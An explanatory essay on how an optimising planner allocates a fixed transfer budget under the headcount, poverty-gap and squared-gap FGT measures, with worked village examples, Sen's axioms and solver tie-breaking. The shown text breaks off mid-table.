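# How an AI planner spends a fixed budget when it counts people above a line, and when it counts how far people fall short

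## What is the planner asked to maximise?

Dividing a fixed budget among people who have too little is a standard problem in the economics of poverty. A government with a cash-transfer programme faces it, and so does a school with a limited number of tutoring hours. Economists call whoever divides the budget the planner. The planner may be a ministry, a charity, or a computer program that learns from survey data whom to pay and how much.

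The planner maximises a score that people have defined. Two reasonable-sounding definitions of "less poverty" can send the money to opposite ends of the poor population, either to those just under the poverty line or to those furthest below it. The wording of the score therefore deserves a close look before anyone asks how to optimise it.

### The allocation problem

The planner has a budget B to spend on a group of n people. Person i has a level yᵢ, usually income or daily consumption, and counts as deprived if yᵢ is below a line z. A deprived person's shortfall is z − yᵢ, and everyone else's is zero. The planner gives person i a transfer tᵢ, which raises their level to yᵢ + tᵢ. Transfers may not be negative, and their sum may not exceed B.

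Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, set up the problem this way. They assumed that the planner receives a budget already raised through taxes or foreign aid and only decides how to spend it. They also assumed perfect targeting, where the planner knows every poor person's income and can pay any amount to any of them. No real programme comes close to that, but it is still the right place to start, because any odd behaviour that appears under perfect information must come from the score, not from bad data.

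Without the rule against negative transfers, as Bourguignon and Fields pointed out, a planner trying to minimise the number of poor people could take money from the very poorest and use it to lift others over the line.

The model also assumes that a transfer raises a person's level one for one. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), a study of transfer policies in 34 countries, makes the same assumption, treating a dollar given as a dollar added to disposable income. The level yᵢ + tᵢ is then what a household could consume if it spent the whole transfer. Some households will save or invest part of the money, and the study presumes that this choice leaves them at least as well off as spending it would. The study leaves out any effect on how much people work and any boost to the local economy. The evidence it reviews suggests that recipients tend, if anything, to earn more from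 other sources, so the assumption is probably cautious for cash.

The quantity y can be money or anything else that has an agreed cutoff, provided that falling short of the cutoff is bad. *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* (Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, 2010) lists studies that apply the same arithmetic to adult literacy scores, children's height for their age and an American scale of food insecurity. With the sign reversed, the arithmetic also fits cases where the problem is excess, such as a body-mass index above 25. The World Bank's *Learning Poverty Measure* (2021) applies it to reading. It sets a minimum proficiency level for the end of primary school, then reports the share of children below it, their average distance from it and the inequality among them. The one-for-one assumption is much less reliable in these settings than it is with cash, since a school provides teaching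 and can't hand out test points directly.

### Three scores from one formula

To choose between plans, the planner needs a loss function: a number it tries to make small, written as a function of a person's level after the transfer. Call it L. The planner's task is then to choose the transfers that minimise

L(y₁ + t₁) + L(y₂ + t₂) + … + L(yₙ + tₙ)

without overspending. A plan is optimal if no other affordable plan has a lower total loss. The word carries no further praise, and a plan can be optimal under one loss function and close to the worst available under another. Poverty scores run downwards, so the planner minimises them, but the difference from maximising is only one of sign: the fewest people below the line means the most people at or above it.

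Nearly all the loss functions that matter here come from one family, which Thorbecke, Foster and Greer (1984), in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures*, introduced. Economists call it the FGT family, after the initials. Its formula is

Pα = (1/n) × Σ ((z − yᵢ)/z)^α

where the sum runs over the people below the line and α (alpha) is zero or any positive number. The fraction inside the brackets is a person's shortfall as a share of the line. Someone with nothing at all has a fraction of 1, and someone a hair below the line has a fraction near 0.

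The exponent α determines how much the depth of a shortfall counts. When α is 0, each fraction becomes 1, so P₀ is the share of people below the line. When α is 1, the fractions stay as they are, so P₁ is the average shortfall over the whole population. When α is 2, each fraction is squared, so deep shortfalls count more than in proportion to their size. Foster and colleagues describe α as a degree of "poverty aversion". A person whose shortfall is twice as large as a neighbour's contributes 2^α times as much to the total, which is the same amount under the headcount, double under the gap and four times as much under the squared gap. As α grows without limit, only the condition of the very poorest matters.

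| Objective | α | Loss for a person at level x below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 0 | 1 |
| Gap | 1 | z − x |
| Severity-weighted | above 1, usually 2 | (z − x)^α |

The table leaves out the division by the line, z, and by the number of people, n. Both are fixed, so dividing by them would rescale every plan's score by the same factor and could not change which plan scores best.

The squared version came out of work on food poverty in Kenya in the late 1970s. Erik Thorbecke and his student Joel Greer wanted a measure that responded to how hungry people were and that they could break down by region and type of household, so they weighted each shortfall by itself. Foster and colleagues recall that the journal's editor was "not anxious to publish 'another poverty index'", but the measures have since become standard at the World Bank and in many United Nations agencies.

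Each measure in the family is a plain average, so a person's contribution depends only on that person's own level. A program can therefore work out how a transfer to one household changes the score without recalculating everyone else's position.

A person exactly on the line counts here as not poor, so the planner can take someone off the count by filling their shortfall exactly. The 1984 paper counted a person on the line as poor, and Foster and colleagues changed the convention in 2010. The choice hardly matters for a survey, but under the 1984 convention the planner would have to lift each person slightly above the line.

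### Ten people and a budget of 75

A hypothetical village of ten people illustrates the three scores. The line is 100, and four people are at or above it. The other six have incomes of 20, 40, 60, 80, 90 and 95, and the planner has 75 to give away.

| Income | Shortfall | Share of the line | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.6400 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.3600 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.1600 |
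| 80 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 215 | 2.15 | 1.2125 |

The headcount starts at 6/10, or 0.6. The gap index starts at 2.15/10, or 0.215, and the squared-gap index starts at 1.2125/10, or about 0.121.

The gap index has the most direct meaning of these measures. The total shortfall of 215 is the cost of bringing all six poor people exactly up to the line. A planner that didn't know who was poor would have to pay 100 to each of the ten villagers, or 1,000 in total, to be sure of bringing all six up to the line. The gap index is the ratio of these two sums, 0.215. *Handbook on Poverty and Inequality* (Haughton and Khandker, 2009) uses this ratio to show how much a programme might save by targeting. It describes the squared gap as hard to interpret and lacking in intuitive appeal. A value of 0.121 means little without another value to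 compare it with.

The budget of 75 covers about 35 percent of the total shortfall, so the planner cannot bring everyone up to the line. Each person's share of the problem depends on which of the three scores is used. The person with an income of 20 accounts for one sixth of the headcount, 37 percent of the gap and 53 percent of the squared gap. The three people at 80, 90 and 95 together account for half of the headcount but only 16 percent of the gap and 4 percent of the squared gap.

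### The popularity of the headcount, and Sen's objection

The headcount is by far the most widely used of the three. The Sustainable Development Goals, a set of global aims for 2030, begin with eradicating extreme poverty. The United Nations' *End poverty in all its forms everywhere* measures progress by indicator 1.1.1, the proportion of the population living below the international poverty line. The United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) defines this as a percentage, using a line of $2.15 a day, and does not account for how far below the line people live. In June 2025 the World Bank raised the line to $3. Our World in Data's *What changed, and why?* (2025) reports that the change added 125 million people to the count without making anyone poorer. Using the new line, the United Nations estimates that 847 million people were extremely poor in 2024 and projects a rate of 10.0 percent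 for 2026.

An indicator of this sort is meant to track progress, and it doesn't specify how a government should share out money. Problems arise when someone makes it a planner's target. An official who wants to reduce the poverty rate also knows, without being told, that the poorest matter, but a program considers only what is in its loss function.

The economist Amartya Sen made the classic case against counting heads. Sen (1976), in *Poverty*, separated two questions that earlier writers had run together: who is poor, and how to combine what is known about the poor into one number. Most of the existing work dealt with drawing the line, and for the rest people simply counted. Sen considered the result a very crude index and, in the article's opening pages, which also appeared in Spanish as *Un enfoque ordinal para medir la pobreza* (1998), set two conditions that a poverty measure ought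 to meet:

1. Monotonicity: if a poor person's income falls and nothing else changes, measured poverty must rise.
2. Transfer: if a poor person gives income to someone richer and nothing else changes, measured poverty must rise.

The headcount fails both monotonicity and the transfer condition. The gap passes monotonicity but fails the transfer condition, because it counts a unit of shortfall the same whoever bears it. The squared gap passes both.

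| Change in the village | Headcount | Gap index | Squared-gap index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.215 | 0.121 |
| The person at 20 loses 10 | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.138 |
| The person at 20 gives 10 to the person at 60 | 0.6 | 0.215 | 0.131 |
| The person at 20 gives 5 to the person at 95 | 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.129 |

The last row is the hardest to justify under the headcount. The poorest villager has given a quarter of a tiny income to someone nearly five times as rich, and the poverty rate has fallen. The planner cannot arrange this exchange itself, because negative transfers are banned, but the exchange would still improve its score.

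Sen's replacement weighted each shortfall by the person's rank among the poor, with the largest weight on the poorest. A person's contribution to the index therefore depends on how many other poor people are better off, so the index cannot be written as a loss function applied to one person at a time. Thorbecke doubted the rank weights and proposed the squared gap instead.

The measures also give different results in real data. Atkinson (1987) reported in *On the Measurement of Poverty* that the United States headcount at the official poverty line was the same in 1974 and 1979, while the average shortfall rose. In Madagascar in 1994, 62.7 percent of unskilled workers were below the line, compared with 51.4 percent of herders and fishermen, according to figures reproduced by Haughton and Khandker. But the squared gap was larger for herders and fishermen, because the poor among them were further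 below the line. A ministry that ranked occupations by need would get a different order from each measure.

Still, the headcount has a serious defence beyond its simplicity. Atkinson cites the economist Harold Watts, who objected in 1968 that "poverty is not really a discrete condition" and that nobody sheds its afflictions by crossing a particular income line. But some people do see poverty as either/or. If a minimum income is a basic right, a person either has it or does not, so it makes sense to count the people deprived of it. The same goes for a line that marks the income a person needs to survive, but only if the chance of survival jumps at that line. If it rises gradually with income, Atkinson notes, Watts's objection may apply again.

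## Whom does the planner help when it counts only people who cross the line?

Suppose the planner has exact data on everyone's income and tries to minimize the number of people below the line. Its best plan is to give people exactly their shortfall, starting with those closest to the line. The deeply poor get nothing until nearly everyone else has reached the line.

### The rule and its proof

Under the headcount, a person's loss is 1 below the line and 0 at or above it. A transfer that covers the person's full shortfall reduces the loss to 0. A smaller transfer leaves it at 1, and any amount beyond the shortfall has no further effect. The planner therefore has no reason to pay anyone an amount other than zero or their full shortfall. It chooses the largest group of people whose shortfalls add up to no more than B and brings them up to the line.

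Each person who crosses the line improves the score by the same amount, so the planner first helps the poor people who cost the least to lift over it. It starts with the person who has the smallest shortfall and moves to the next smallest, until it doesn't have enough money left to lift the next person over the line.

An exchange argument proves that no affordable plan lifts more people than paying from the smallest shortfall up. If an affordable plan lifts k people who are not the k with the smallest shortfalls, it pays for some person a outside that group and leaves out some person b in it. Paying for b instead of a still lifts k people and costs no more, because b's shortfall is no larger than a's. After at most k such swaps, the plan lifts exactly the k people with the smallest shortfalls, for no more money than at the start. The budget therefore covers those k people, so paying from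 the smallest shortfall up lifts at least k.

In the village of ten, the planner could spend its 75 on the people with incomes of 40, 90 and 95, whose shortfalls are 60, 10 and 5. That would lift three people over the line. If it helped the person at 80 instead of the person at 40, it would still lift three people and would have 40 left, exactly enough to lift the person at 60 as well.

| Income | Cost of crossing | Running total | Transfer with a budget of 75 |
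|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 90 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 80 | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| 60 | 40 | 75 | 40 |
| 40 | 60 | 135 | 0 |
| 20 | 80 | 215 | 0 |

Lifting those four people over the line uses up the budget, and the villagers at 40 and 20 get nothing. No other plan lifts four people over the line, since lifting any other group of four would cost more than 75. The headcount falls by two thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2. The gap index falls by 35 percent and the squared-gap index by only 18 percent, because the two largest shortfalls remain unchanged.

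The proof holds only if every crossing counts the same, which isn't true when a programme pays whole households and the score counts their members, as in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* Suppose one household is a single person 10 short of the line, and another has five members who are each 12 short, so lifting it costs 60. With a budget of 60, a planner that starts with the smallest shortfall per person lifts the single person and then cannot afford the other household. Skipping the single person would have let it lift all five. Computer scientists call this a knapsack problem, where the aim is to pack the most value into a limited space when the items differ in both size and value. The error is small in a large population, because the number of people lifted is below the best possible count by fewer people than live in the first household the planner cannot afford.

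### The Type-r allocation

Bourguignon and Fields state the general result as their Proposition 1. If the score is the headcount, or any FGT measure with α below 1, the best allocation is Type-r, which gives the whole budget to the richest of the poor. (The opposite, Type-p, starts with the poorest and is best under the squared gap.) Bourguignon and Fields plotted each person's income after the transfer against their income before it. The graph follows the 45-degree line, where income doesn't change, up to a critical income, and above that it is flat at the poverty line. The budget and the distribution of incomes determine the critical income but don't change the graph's shape.

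In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* the same rule appears as a formula. Write c for the critical income, or cutoff. The transfer to a person with income y is then

t(y) = z − y if y lies between c and z, and 0 otherwise.

The cutoff falls as the budget grows. In the village, a budget of 75 puts it anywhere from 40 to just under 60.

Bourguignon and Fields also worked out the cutoff for a simple population in which the incomes of the poor run evenly from zero up to the line. If the planner spends b per poor person on lifting people over the line, the cutoff is

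c = z − √(2zb).

The average shortfall in this population is half the line, so b = z/2 would bring everyone up to the line. A quarter of that budget, b = z/8, gives a cutoff of z/2 and so lifts half of the poor. A budget that covers a fraction f of the total shortfall lifts a fraction √f of the poor. The poorest tenth get nothing until the budget covers 81 percent of the total shortfall. A programme that aims to reduce the headcount therefore makes its fastest progress at the start, when it lifts the people who need the least.

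### Who gets how much

From the poorest villager to the least poor, the transfers are 0, 0, 40, 20, 10 and 5. The largest goes to the person at 60, who is the poorest to receive anything. The person at 40 gets nothing, so the gap between these two grows from 20 to 60.

The rule can even treat two people with the same income differently. If the village had two people at 60 and the planner had only 40 left for them, it would have to give all of it to one person, because splitting the money would raise both only to 80, below the line.

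The planner raises everyone it helps exactly to the line, because giving anyone more would leave less money for getting the next person across. One bad week could put any of them back below it, and the score does not include that risk.

This planner doesn't count help that leaves a person below the line. If it gave the whole 75 to the person at 20, that person's income would rise to 95, nearly five times what it was, but the headcount would stay at 0.6. Castleman, Foster and Smith (2015), in *Person Equivalent Headcount Measures of Poverty*, describe the same problem in a whole country. The headcount would show no progress if every extremely poor person rose to just under the line, but it would show an improvement if one person just under the line crossed it while all the other poor people became extremely poor. They quote a later warning from Sen that a government focused on the headcount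 "faces a strong temptation to concentrate on the richest among the poor", and they extend it to charities and aid agencies that are held accountable for the same number.

A larger budget helps the poorest last. Raising it from 35 to 75 gives all the extra 40 to the person at 60. The next 60 goes to the person at 40. The person at 20 crosses only when the budget reaches 215, the village's total shortfall. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* introduces a test for this behaviour. A rule is "weakly equitable" if every increase in the budget gives a poorer person at least as much as a richer one, comparing people by their incomes after the transfers already made. In the village, the headcount rule fails the test at every crossing except the last.

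### Money that buys no crossing

With a budget of 75, the planner happens to have nothing left over. With a budget of 60, it spends 35 to lift the people at 95, 90 and 80 to the line and has 25 left. The next crossing costs 40, so the last 25 cannot improve the score. The planner scores the same whether it gives the 25 to the person at 20, whose income would more than double, gives it to the person at 60 or to someone already above the line, or keeps it.

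The planner could also lift the person at 60 instead of the person at 80, since 5 + 10 + 40 comes to 55, and three people would still cross the line. Paying the smallest shortfalls first is always one of the best plans, but when money is left over, other plans may be equally good.

Economists have treated the leftover money in different ways. Bourguignon and Fields (1990) gave it to the next person in the queue, who moves closer to the poverty line without reaching it. In *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures, and Optimal Transfers*, Fields and Bourguignon (1997) remarked that under the headcount it does not matter who gets the leftover. Subramanian (2004), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy with an Egalitarian Constraint*, left it unspent, assuming that money that cannot reduce measured poverty would do more good elsewhere, such as in infrastructure. In his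 example, three people have incomes of 10, 30 and 40, the line is 50 and the budget is 40. The planner pays 10 to the person at 40 and 20 to the person at 30, then returns the remaining 10 and gives the poorest person nothing.

Foster, Seth and colleagues (2013) give a starker case in *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book. Four poor people have incomes of $80, $100, $800 and $1,000, the line is $1,100 and the budget is $1,000. The planner pays $100 and $300 to the two people nearest the line, which cuts the number of poor people from four to two. The other two need $1,000 and $1,020 to reach the line, so the planner has no incentive to spend the remaining $600. Splitting it equally between them would raise their incomes from $80 and $100 to $380 and $400.

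How much the leftover money matters depends on the size of the population. The leftover is always smaller than the shortfall of the next person on the list. In the example from *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, it is 60 percent of the budget because there are only four poor people, with a wide gap between the upper two and the lower two. In a national programme with a single budget, it would be a negligible share. That share would grow if the programme split its money among thousands of villages and each planner worked alone.

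### Taking from the poorest, and a rule to protect them

The ban on negative transfers also matters in the village. With a budget of 60, the planner has 25 left over and needs another 15 to lift the person at 60. If it could take that 15 from the poorest villager, who has 20, it would lower the headcount from 0.3 to 0.2 and leave that villager with 5.

Subramanian kept the headcount as the score but added a stricter rule, that a poorer person must never get less than a less poor one. He concluded that the planner would then lift the poorest person first and work upwards. His own example does not establish this, because two ways of spending the budget obey the rule and score the same. Giving the whole 40 to the poorest person lifts one person over the line, and so does paying 15, 15 and 10.

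His conclusion fails in the village. With a budget of 100, a planner that starts from the bottom lifts only the person at 20, on whom it spends 80. It could lift three people for 95 and still obey the rule by paying 20 to each of the four poorest, 10 to the person at 90 and 5 to the person at 95. The poorest villager then gets something only because the planner has to match what it pays to people nearer the line. The planner has no other reason to help anyone it cannot lift.

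### Powers between 0 and 1

Proposition 1 also covers FGT measures with α between 0 and 1, which, unlike a headcount, depend on how far each person falls short. When α is ½, a person's loss is the square root of their shortfall, so a shortfall twice as large counts only about 1.41 times as much. Two shortfalls of 20 add more to the total loss than one shortfall of 40 (8.9 against 6.3), although they cost the same to fill.

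The planner has 60 to spend against a total shortfall of 215, so if it wastes nothing, it leaves a shortfall of 155 however it divides the money. It can only decide how that 155 is spread across people. Each further unit of shortfall on the same person adds less to the loss than the unit before, so the loss is smallest when the 155 is concentrated on as few people as possible. The planner may not take money away, so nobody's shortfall can grow. The person at 20 therefore keeps a shortfall of 80, and the person at 40 keeps one of 60. The person at 60 gets 25 and is left 15 short, and everyone nearer the line crosses it.

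This is the headcount plan, except that the leftover budget now has a definite use. Once three people have crossed the line, the planner can compare what the remaining 25 would achieve for each person still below it.

| Who gets the last 25 | Change in shortfall | People lifted | Fall in the sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at 60 | 40 to 15 | 0 | 2.45 |
| Person at 40 | 60 to 35 | 0 | 1.83 |
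| Person at 20 | 80 to 55 | 0 | 1.53 |

Subramanian calls this version "type-r+" to mark that it spends the whole budget. He also notes that measures with α between 0 and 1 pass Sen's monotonicity condition but fail the transfer condition, because they improve when a poor person gives money to a less poor one, even if neither crosses the line. A planner can therefore use a measure that worsens with every loss to the poorest and still send the money to the people nearest the line. To direct money towards the poorest, the planner needs a measure that gives more weight to a unit of shortfall when the person is further below the line.

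## Whom does it help when it counts how far people fall short?

When a planner minimises the sum of shortfalls, every unit of money that reaches someone below the line reduces the total, even if that person never crosses it. Unlike a planner that counts people above the line, it has no reason to ignore those it cannot lift over the line, but it has no reason to prefer them either. If it raises each shortfall to a power above one before adding them up, it has to start with the poorest.

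### The gap objective leaves a tie

Each unit of money given to someone below the line cuts the total shortfall by one, whoever receives it, while money given to someone already at the line doesn't reduce it. So if the budget B is no larger than the total shortfall, and the planner spends all of it without giving anyone more than their shortfall, the total falls by exactly B. Bourguignon and Fields call such a plan "poverty-efficient", and their Proposition 3 states that all poverty-efficient plans reduce the gap measure by the same amount.

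In the village of ten, the budget of 75 cuts the total shortfall from 215 to 140 under each of these plans:

| Plan | Paid to 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 95 | Shortfall left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the line first | 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 140 |
| Everything to the poorest | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| Equal payments, capped at the shortfall | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 140 |
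| In proportion to shortfall | 27.9 | 20.9 | 14.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 140 |

There are infinitely many others. The objective does rule out waste, such as paying 20 to the person at 90, who needs only 10 to reach the line. Beyond that, Bourguignon and Fields conclude that the gap measure "offers no guidance on how to allocate an anti-poverty budget".

The gap index averages shortfalls over the whole population, but an official might instead ask for the average shortfall among those who are still poor, which scores the plans differently. The plan that starts with the people nearest the line leaves two people poor, with an average shortfall of 70, up from about 36 before any money was spent. A plan that lifts nobody over the line leaves six people poor, with an average of about 23. As Bourguignon and Fields note, this measure gives the same score to all plans that keep the number of poor people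 the same. The score also worsens with each person who crosses the line, because the remaining shortfall of 140 is divided by fewer people.

### How software breaks the tie

A program has to return one plan, even when many have the same score. Suppose it works down its list of villagers and fills each shortfall until the money runs out. If the list runs from poorest to richest, the person at 20 gets all 75. If it runs from richest to poorest, the program reproduces the headcount plan and the two poorest villagers get nothing. If the list is alphabetical, who gets the money depends on their surnames. All of these plans have the best possible score, so checking the score would not reveal the difference.

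Larger programmes would probably use a solver, which is general-purpose software for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. The gap problem is a linear program because both the score and the constraints are sums of the transfers. The affordable plans form a flat-sided shape, and many solvers return one of its corners, where at most one person gets a partial payment and everyone else gets either nothing or their full shortfall. A solver that returns only corners could return the headcount plan or the plan that gives everything to the poorest, but never equal or proportional payments.

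Matt J (2019) tried a problem of the same form in *Does function linprog by interior point method have crossover process*, a thread on a forum for users of the mathematical software MATLAB, dividing 5 between two equally valuable uses. An older algorithm gave each use 2.5. The newer one always seemed to return a corner, where one use gets everything, and he did not know why. This is one user's test, but the behaviour is normal for such software. Gurobi, which makes a commercial solver, says on its support site that different sequences of steps may lead to different optimal solutions, and that the easiest way to change the sequence is to change the random seed.

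*Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how this can affect people. Five children want the last three places at a school, and two of them are twins who will only attend together. The school can admit the twins and any one of the others, or the three others. At their default settings, Gurobi and another solver, CPLEX, always chose the three others, whatever the order of the input, so the twins were left out "for no clear reason".

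Kidney exchange raises the same problem with much higher stakes. These programmes swap donors between patients whose own willing donors are incompatible with them. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes a case in which two patients could each swap with the same third pair, but only one of them can do so. The standard algorithm may choose either patient, and the choice "depends on details of the solver". The paper proposes breaking such ties by attributes of the patients, such as age. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) instead uses a lottery to choose among the optimal solutions, with the chances set to satisfy a chosen standard of fairness. Demeulemeester and colleagues also recommend lotteries. In the school example, choosing the three single children 40 percent of the time and each of the other solutions 20 percent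 of the time gives every child a 60 percent chance.

A lottery is a good way to choose among tied solutions when they are equally desirable, as Demeulemeester and colleagues assume. The plans that minimise the gap in the village don't seem equally desirable. A lottery over them could leave the person at 20 with nothing, and few people would think the villager at 95 had an equal claim. Money can also be divided, unlike a school place or a kidney. So the planner can keep the gap as its main score and choose among the tied plans with a second score, most obviously the squared gap.

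### Raising the poorest together

With a power of two, a person with shortfall s adds s² to the loss. Giving that person a small unit of money reduces the loss by about 2s. The first unit therefore reduces the loss by about 160 if it goes to the person at 20, whose shortfall is 80, and by about 10 if it goes to the person at 95.

The planner starts with the person at 20. Each unit shrinks this person's shortfall, so the next unit is worth slightly less. When this person reaches 40, a unit is worth the same to either of the two poorest villagers, so the planner raises both together. When they reach 60, it includes a third person.

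| Who rises | From | To | Cost | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person at 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| The two poorest | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| The three poorest | 60 | 65 | 15 | 75 |

The planner gives the three poorest villagers 45, 25 and 5, which brings each of them to 65. The other three poor villagers get nothing, and nobody crosses the line.

No other plan does as well. Suppose a plan gives money to someone who ends up higher than another poor person. Moving a small amount from the higher person to the lower one would reduce the loss, because the lower person gains more from each unit, so the plan was not the best. In the best plan, therefore, all recipients finish at the same level, and everyone who gets nothing already has at least that much. Only one such level uses up the budget exactly, so there is only one best plan.

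This is Bourguignon and Fields's Proposition 2: for any FGT measure with α above 1, the best allocation is Type-p, which spends the whole budget on the poorest of the poor. Yamin (2026), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, a study mainly concerned with noisy income data, gives the result for exact incomes as a formula:

t(y) = z − y − λ if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.

Here λ (lambda) is the shortfall that each recipient is left with, and the planner chooses it so that the transfers add up to B. If the budget can close every shortfall, λ is zero. In the village, λ is 35, so anyone who is more than 35 short gets their shortfall minus 35, and everyone else gets nothing.

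Yamin also describes the plan geometrically. The payments that would end poverty in the village are 80, 60, 40, 20, 10 and 5, which the planner cannot afford. For any other plan, the sum of the squared shortfalls equals the squared straight-line distance between that plan and this ideal list. Minimising the squared gap therefore means finding the affordable plan closest to the ideal one, which mathematicians call a projection. With two households, if the budget is more than enough to close the difference between their incomes, it does that first and then raises both. Otherwise, the poorer household gets everything.

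Yamin's loss function also penalises raising anyone above the line. That makes no difference here, because a planner with exact incomes never does so.

The formula also avoids the knapsack problem that a headcount planner faces when households differ in size. Yamin considers whole areas, where everyone in an area gets the same payment. An area with twice as many people costs twice as much to help but also counts twice as much in the score, so the same formula applies. With 60 to spend on the single person who is 10 short and the household of five who are each 12 short, the severity-weighted planner pays about 8.3 to the single person and 10.3 to each of the five, which leaves all six about 1.7 short.

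### What a larger budget buys

Each increase in the budget goes to whoever is lowest at that point. With a budget of 120, the four poorest villagers are at 80, and with 185, all six are at 95. They cross the line together when the budget reaches 215. At any smaller budget, the headcount stays at 0.6.

The pattern is the same in the population whose incomes run evenly from zero to the line. If the planner spends b per poor person, Bourguignon and Fields find that the common level is

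a = √(2zb).

A budget that covers a fraction f of the total shortfall therefore raises the poorest people to √f of the line. Covering a quarter of the shortfall brings everyone to at least half the line. People in the top tenth of the poor get nothing until the budget covers 81 percent of the shortfall, which is also when a headcount planner would first reach the bottom tenth.

### Why the size of the power doesn't matter here

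The argument for the common level requires only that a unit of money reduces the loss more when it goes to the poorer of two people, no matter how much more. An exponent of 1.1 barely favours the poorer person and an exponent of 10 favours them enormously, but both lead to transfers of 45, 25 and 5. Yamin notes that, with exact incomes, the best allocation is the same for every exponent above one, so squaring the shortfalls leads to the same transfers as cubing them.

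A planner with no loss function could arrive at the same plan by making the lowest income as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In the village, it can't get the lowest income above 65, because bringing the three poorest any higher would cost more than 75. Subramanian describes Type-p as implementing "a sort of 'lexicographic maximin' principle", and links the FGT measures at very large α to the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst off. The planner has to check who is worst off after every unit. If it gave all 75 to the person at 20, that person would end up at 95 and the person at 40 would become the worst off.

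Frank and Murota (2018), in *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II*, prove that three methods select the same solutions when amounts come in whole units, such as coins or hours of tutoring: minimising the sum of squares, minimising any other loss that rises ever more steeply, and helping the worst off first. With a budget of 76, for instance, the odd coin would go to one of the three poorest, and it would not matter which.

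The reason is a property called majorisation. If we list the shortfalls that remain after a plan from largest to smallest and add them up one at a time, the running totals for the levelling plan are 35, 70, 105, 125, 135 and 140. For the headcount plan they are 80, then 140 at every later step. No plan that spends 75 has a smaller running total than the levelling plan at any step. A plan with this property has the lowest total loss under every convex loss function, meaning one where the gain from removing one more unit of shortfall never shrinks as the shortfall grows.

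Such a plan does not always exist. In *A characterization of simultaneous optimization, majorization, and (bi)submodular polyhedra*, Schoot Uiterkamp (2022) shows that among closed, bounded sets of allowed plans with no gaps or dents, only base polyhedra guarantee one whatever people start with. A base polyhedron has a fixed total and a cap on what each group may receive. Adding a person to a group raises its cap by no more than adding the same person to a smaller group within it. Dividing a budget freely among villagers fits this description, but more complicated restrictions may not.

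An example from Frank and Murota, restated in shortfalls, shows how the power can start to matter. Suppose a programme must choose between two ready-made packages for four people. One leaves shortfalls of 30, 10, 10 and 10, and the other leaves 20, 20, 20 and 0, so both total 60.

| Power | Loss with 30, 10, 10, 10 | Loss with 20, 20, 20, 0 | Better package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 259 | 268 | First |
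| 2 | 1,200 | 1,200 | Tie |
| 3 | 30,000 | 24,000 | Second |

A planner restricted to packages like these would need a reason for its choice of power.

Levelling also works well when the money arrives in stages. *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* (Banerjee, Deo-Campo Vuong and Kleinberg, 2026) studies a funder that must hand out each sum as it comes in, without knowing how much will follow or who will be eligible next time. The water-filling rule gives each new sum to the eligible recipients who have received the least so far. It may do worse than a plan made with hindsight, but for essentially every objective that favours equality, no other rule has a better worst case. The result concerns amounts received from the funder, so it treats everyone as starting from zero. In the village, where everyone remains eligible and the planner knows all the incomes, instalments of 35 and 40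 lead to the same outcome as a single payment of 75.

### The two plans compared

| Measure | Before | Headcount plan | Severity-weighted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes of the six | 20, 40, 60, 80, 90, 95 | 20, 40, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 65, 65, 65, 80, 90, 95 |
| Lowest income | 20 | 20 | 65 |
| Headcount | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total shortfall | 215 | 140 | 140 |
| Squared-gap index | 0.121 | 0.100 | 0.042 |

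Both plans leave the same total shortfall, so a planner scored on that total would be indifferent between them, even though the poorest villager's income more than triples under one plan and does not change under the other.

Under the squared gap, the last few units before the line count for very little. Spending 5 to bring the person at 95 up to the line reduces the sum of squared fractions by 0.0025. Spending the same 5 on the person at 20 reduces it by 0.0775, 31 times as much. Bourguignon and Fields observe that the gain from lifting someone out of poverty shrinks to nothing as that person's starting point approaches the line. Anyone who thinks that crossing the line matters in itself will see this as a defect of the measure. Subramanian reports another complaint, that such rules uphold "the dictatorship of the weakest/poorest". In the village, the person at 80 is a fifth short of the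 line and gets nothing while anyone is below 80.

A planner that wants a small total shortfall but is unsure where the line belongs has a reason to choose the severity-weighted plan, which starts at the bottom, even if it does not square the shortfalls. Bourguignon and Fields point out that Type-p allocations leave the smallest total shortfall at every possible line. If the line were 99 instead of 100, the headcount plan would leave a total shortfall of 138 and the severity-weighted plan 134, because the headcount plan would have raised four people one unit above the line. With a line of 80, the figures would be 100 and 45.

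### Adding an egalitarian constraint

A planner can also keep the same score but restrict which plans it may choose. Bourguignon and Fields ended their 1990 paper by suggesting that payments in proportion to shortfall might sometimes be best, although none of the usual measures singles out that plan. Subramanian followed up on this suggestion by testing two egalitarian constraints. The weaker one requires that a poorer person never gets a smaller payment than a less poor one. The stronger one requires that the planner never fills a smaller fraction of a poorer person's shortfall than of a less poor person's.

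All the plans in the next table leave a total shortfall of 140:

| Plan | Meets weaker constraint | Meets stronger constraint | Headcount | Squared-gap index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the line first | No | No | 0.2 | 0.100 |
| Equal payments, capped | Yes | No | 0.4 | 0.069 |
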